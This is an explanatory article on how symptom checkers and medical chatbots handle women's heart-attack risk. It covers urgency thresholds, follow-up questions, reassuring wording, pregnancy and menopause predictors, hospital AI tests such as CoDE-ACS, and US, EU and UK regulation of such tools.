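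Suppose a woman's symptoms give her a 40% chance of a panic attack, a 1.5% chance of a heart attack, a 0.8% chance of a blood clot in the lungs and a 0.2% chance of a torn aorta. None of the three dangerous conditions reaches a 2% threshold on its own, but their combined probability is 2.5%. If all three are equally harmful to miss, the tool should send her to hospital. It can still tell her that a panic attack is the most likely cause. Unlike Wong's proposal, the layer uses the probability of each dangerous condition.

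No published study appears to have compared the same tool with and without an urgency layer, so the evidence is indirect. The symptom checkers that Wallace and colleagues tested often gave heart attack patients urgent advice without listing heart attack first, so a tool can judge urgency correctly even when its diagnosis is wrong. An urgency layer also leads to more needless visits, and how many depends on the threshold for urgent advice.

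In a chatbot, the layer should probably be a separate program that the language model cannot overrule. The UK government's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, on a regulator-supervised scheme for testing medical AI, found that devices built on language models may start to act outside their intended purpose without active guardrails. But a program with fixed rules can miss unusual descriptions. If it searches for "chest pain", it may miss a woman who writes that a belt seems to be tightening around her ribs. One solution is for the language model to interpret the message and the fixed program to set the urgency.

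### Follow-up questions

More information about a person's symptoms makes a tool's advice depend less on base rates, so better questions can reduce the influence of sex. The tool should ask men and women the same questions about their symptoms and give emergency advice as soon as the answers justify it. A checker that asks 25 questions first, as K Health's does, could delay help for someone who needs an ambulance.

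Questions are better at raising concern than removing it. If a woman has a 5% risk of acute coronary syndrome, an answer would have to cut her odds by about 60% to bring her below a 2% threshold. For a man with a 10% risk, the cut would have to be more than 80%. Few single answers are likely to be that informative. Even in the other direction, typical features barely raised women's odds in the hospital study described earlier. A cautious tool would therefore let answers raise the urgency freely, but lower it only when studies that included enough women support doing so.

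Some of a patient's answers should not lower the estimated risk of a heart attack without good evidence. Certain heart attacks that are more common in women can follow emotional stress, so a recent argument or bereavement does not rule one out, even if it seems to point to panic. Nor does an old diagnosis of anxiety, because people with anxiety can also have heart attacks.

### Wording that does not reassure by sex

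A tool can undermine its own correct advice by putting a reassuring statement before it. "Heart attacks are uncommon in women your age" may be true, but it gives a woman with a 3% risk a reason to ignore the next sentence, which tells her to go to hospital. It would be safer to say that her symptoms could come from a heart attack, that most people with these symptoms are not having one, and that she needs tests now to find out. The same wording would suit a man given the same advice.

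There is little evidence about wording. *AI HeartBot to Increase Women’s Awareness and Knowledge of Heart Attacks*, by Fukuoka, Kim and colleagues, tested a chatbot that teaches women about heart attacks by text message. Heart specialists wrote its messages in advance, and the first tells anyone with a medical emergency to call 911. The 92 women in the study rated their confidence before a single session, which averaged 13 minutes, and again four to six weeks later. At the second rating, they were more confident that they could recognise a heart attack, call an ambulance and reach an emergency room within an hour.

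The study had no comparison group, and it measured confidence rather than knowledge or behaviour. The women also became surer that they could tell a heart attack from other medical problems, which doctors often can't do without a blood test. That added confidence could be harmful, because a woman who wrongly trusts her judgement may stay at home.

It is also unclear how people respond when told their risk is low. *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 heart doctors and 20 patients in the Netherlands about a program that uses medical records to rule out coronary disease. Many interviewees doubted that a low result would reassure patients enough to forgo a scan. This seems to conflict with the finding that people follow self-care advice more readily than emergency advice. But these patients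 had already seen a cardiologist about their symptoms and were imagining a choice between reassurance and a scan. For someone at home, accepting the reassurance is also the easier option.

### Whether the urgency step should use sex

Removing sex from the urgency step ensures that a man and a woman who give the same answers get the same advice. An earlier example showed that this advice is not always more cautious for the woman than the advice she would get if sex were included. The table adds a third rule, which uses the higher of the two risks for both sexes. It compares all three rules on two invented sets of symptoms, assuming equal numbers of men and women and a threshold of 2%.

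| Rule | Men's risk 3%, women's 1.5% | Men's risk 2.5%, women's 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Use each sex's own risk | Sends men only | Sends men only |
| Ignore sex | Sends everyone (average 2.25%) | Sends nobody (average 1.75%) |
| Use the higher risk for both | Sends everyone | Sends everyone |

Using the higher risk never makes the advice less cautious for either sex, but it can lead to more needless visits. With the second set of symptoms, it would cause 99 needless visits for each additional case found in a woman, about twice as many as a 2% threshold allows.

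For the first set of symptoms, the right answer depends on how many diagnoses were missed. If enough were missed, a recorded risk of 1.5% could mean a true risk just above the threshold, as in the earlier example.

When symptoms put both sexes well above the threshold, such as sudden crushing chest pain with sweating in a 60-year-old smoker, the tool loses almost nothing by leaving sex out, and the simpler rule is easier to check. Closer to the threshold, sex is informative, so it is better to keep it and correct the estimate of women's risk for missed cases as far as the evidence allows. If the evidence does not show which side of the threshold women fall on, using the men's risk figure for both sexes is a reasonable precaution, provided that the developer counts the extra visits that result.

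A patient's sex can also be a reason for more caution. A tool that left out sex and recent pregnancy would miss a warning sign of a torn coronary artery.

Doctors disagree about whether women need separate tools. Drogt and colleagues interviewed 11 doctors. Three were very positive about a program that treats the sexes differently, while another three accepted that symptoms differ but were not convinced that diagnosis needs a separate algorithm. Most of the patients in the study liked the idea, including three women whose own heart symptoms had gone unrecognised.

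### Pregnancy and menopause as predictors

When a model predicts poorly in women because it lacks information, an obvious remedy is to add facts that apply only to them, such as age at menopause. Ashcroft and colleagues cite pooled data on 301,438 women. Compared with those who reached menopause at 50 or 51, women who reached it before 40 had 1.55 times the rate of cardiovascular disease, and those who reached it between 40 and 44 had 1.30 times the rate. Diabetes in pregnancy and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, are also associated with higher risk.

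Adding such facts to risk models has nevertheless improved predictions only slightly or not at all in the studies that Ashcroft and colleagues describe. They cite a review of nine studies, most of which looked only at pregnancy, and a UK Biobank study of 13 factors specific to women. One likely reason is that pre-eclampsia often leads to high blood pressure, which the models already include. Another is that most studies recruited women in their fifties, but these factors may predict risk better in younger women.

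Wambua, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*, found a modest benefit in a larger British study, which followed 567,667 women aged 15 to 49 after a pregnancy. QRISK3 ranked their risk with a C-statistic (a measure similar to the AUC) of 0.703, and an updated model that included pregnancy and reproductive history reached 0.726. The updated model was also better calibrated for women who had had pre-eclampsia, postnatal depression or a premature birth. Some of the gain may have come from refitting the model to these women rather than from the added history, and nobody has yet tested the updated model on a separate population. Only 0.38% of the women had a cardiovascular event within ten years.

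A small average gain in accuracy can still matter to the few women it affects. In the earlier SCORE2 example, the 60-year-old woman who smoked had a ten-year risk of 6.9%. If she had reached menopause before 40 and the ratio of 1.55 applied to her, her risk would be about 10.5%. Most women did not reach menopause that early, so their estimates and the model's average accuracy would barely change.

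Questions about pregnancy and menopause cost little to ask, and a woman can answer them at home. QR4, the successor to QRISK3, already includes pre-eclampsia and postnatal depression, and Ashcroft and colleagues call it the first and only tool in clinical use to include such factors. McGill University has also announced a model for women of reproductive age, which its developers still have to validate in Canada and the United States. But all these models estimate risk over years, and they do not show how much a past pregnancy complication should change the advice to a woman with current chest pain.

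### Heart tests that work for both sexes

Models that use clinical tests have produced more striking results. Researchers in Edinburgh developed CoDE-ACS, a program that combines a patient's troponin level with age, sex, medical history and heart tracing. It gives a score from 0 to 100 instead of applying a single troponin limit to everyone. According to the British Heart Foundation's *Artificial intelligence could help narrow heart attack gender gap*, the researchers built it using data from 10,038 hospital patients, 48% of them women, and tested it on 3,035 patients outside the UK, 31% of them women.

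The charity, which funded the work, reports that the program ruled out heart attacks with 99.5% accuracy. Of the patients it flagged as probable heart attacks, 83.7% were having one, compared with 49.4% of those flagged by existing methods. About three in ten patients fell between the two groups and needed a second blood test. The charity says the program performed consistently across the sexes but gives no separate figures for women, so the program could miss a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men.

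Another model treats sex as a matter of degree. Researchers at Imperial College London used more than a million heart tracings from 180,000 patients to measure how closely a tracing resembles the typical male or female pattern. Rey, in *AI model reads ECGs to identify female patients at higher risk*, reports that women with more typically male tracings tended to have larger heart chambers and more muscle. They also had a significantly higher risk of heart attack and heart failure, and the senior researcher said many were at higher risk than the average man.

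The model partly answers the objection that a person with symptoms is asking about themselves rather than a population, because it can identify a high-risk woman whom a calculator would place near the female average. But identifying her does not by itself prevent a heart attack, and a trial is needed to show whether using the model does. The university said that NHS trials of a related model would begin in late 2025, with the women's model alongside it.

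Neither program would work in a symptom checker as it is. CoDE-ACS needs a blood test, and the other program needs a hospital tracing, which records the heart from twelve angles, while a typical smartwatch records it from one. For home users, such programs are mainly a reason to go to hospital, because a woman's chance of a correct diagnosis there may be improving.

### Which rules apply in late 2026

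Few of these changes are required, and some tools are not regulated as medical devices. Whether a tool is regulated depends largely on what its maker says it is for and what it shows the user.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment. But in a 2022 policy on medical apps, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against certain lower-risk software. Examples include apps that use a symptom checklist to list possible conditions and advise when to see a professional, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. Many traditional symptom checkers fit one of these descriptions.

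The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains a separate legal exemption that covers only software for health professionals who can review the reasons for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover tools for patients, though the 2022 policy still applies. The same document treats software as a device if it analyses signals from a wearable to monitor whether someone is having a heart attack.

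Wellness products face fewer rules. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a watch can show heart rate trends and suggest that seeing a professional may be helpful. It stops being a wellness product if it names a disease, calls a reading abnormal or prompts a specific clinical action. Software that analyses heart tracings doesn't qualify either. A clear instruction to go to hospital with a possible heart attack would therefore disqualify a product, which gives companies that want to avoid regulation a reason to keep their warnings vague.

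The regulatory status of general-purpose chatbots is less clear. The FDA wrote its examples with checklists and questionnaires in mind. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither of the documents the agency issued in January 2026 specifically mentions artificial intelligence. A company can argue that a chatbot it does not market for diagnosis is not a medical device, even if millions of people use it for that purpose.

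The European Union's written rules are stricter. Its Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as a missed heart attack could. Software for lifestyle and well-being is exempt, and some older products can stay on the market under earlier rules until the end of 2028. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices.

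Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether a symptom checker is a medical device by what it displays. Under the MHRA's *Appendix 1*, a checker may be a device if it shows how likely each condition is, but probably isn't one if it lists every matching condition in alphabetical order. Most checkers that count as devices are in class I, the lowest class, and their makers generally certify them themselves. A checker is in class IIa if it allows direct diagnosis, and a tool for the public may meet that test just by suggesting a diagnosis.

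Software that only directs people to suitable care, such as a GP or A&E, is also unlikely to count as a device. A checker that told a woman she was probably having a panic attack and should see her GP could therefore need outside approval. One that sent her to the GP without giving a reason might not, even though the delay would be just as dangerous if she was having a heart attack.
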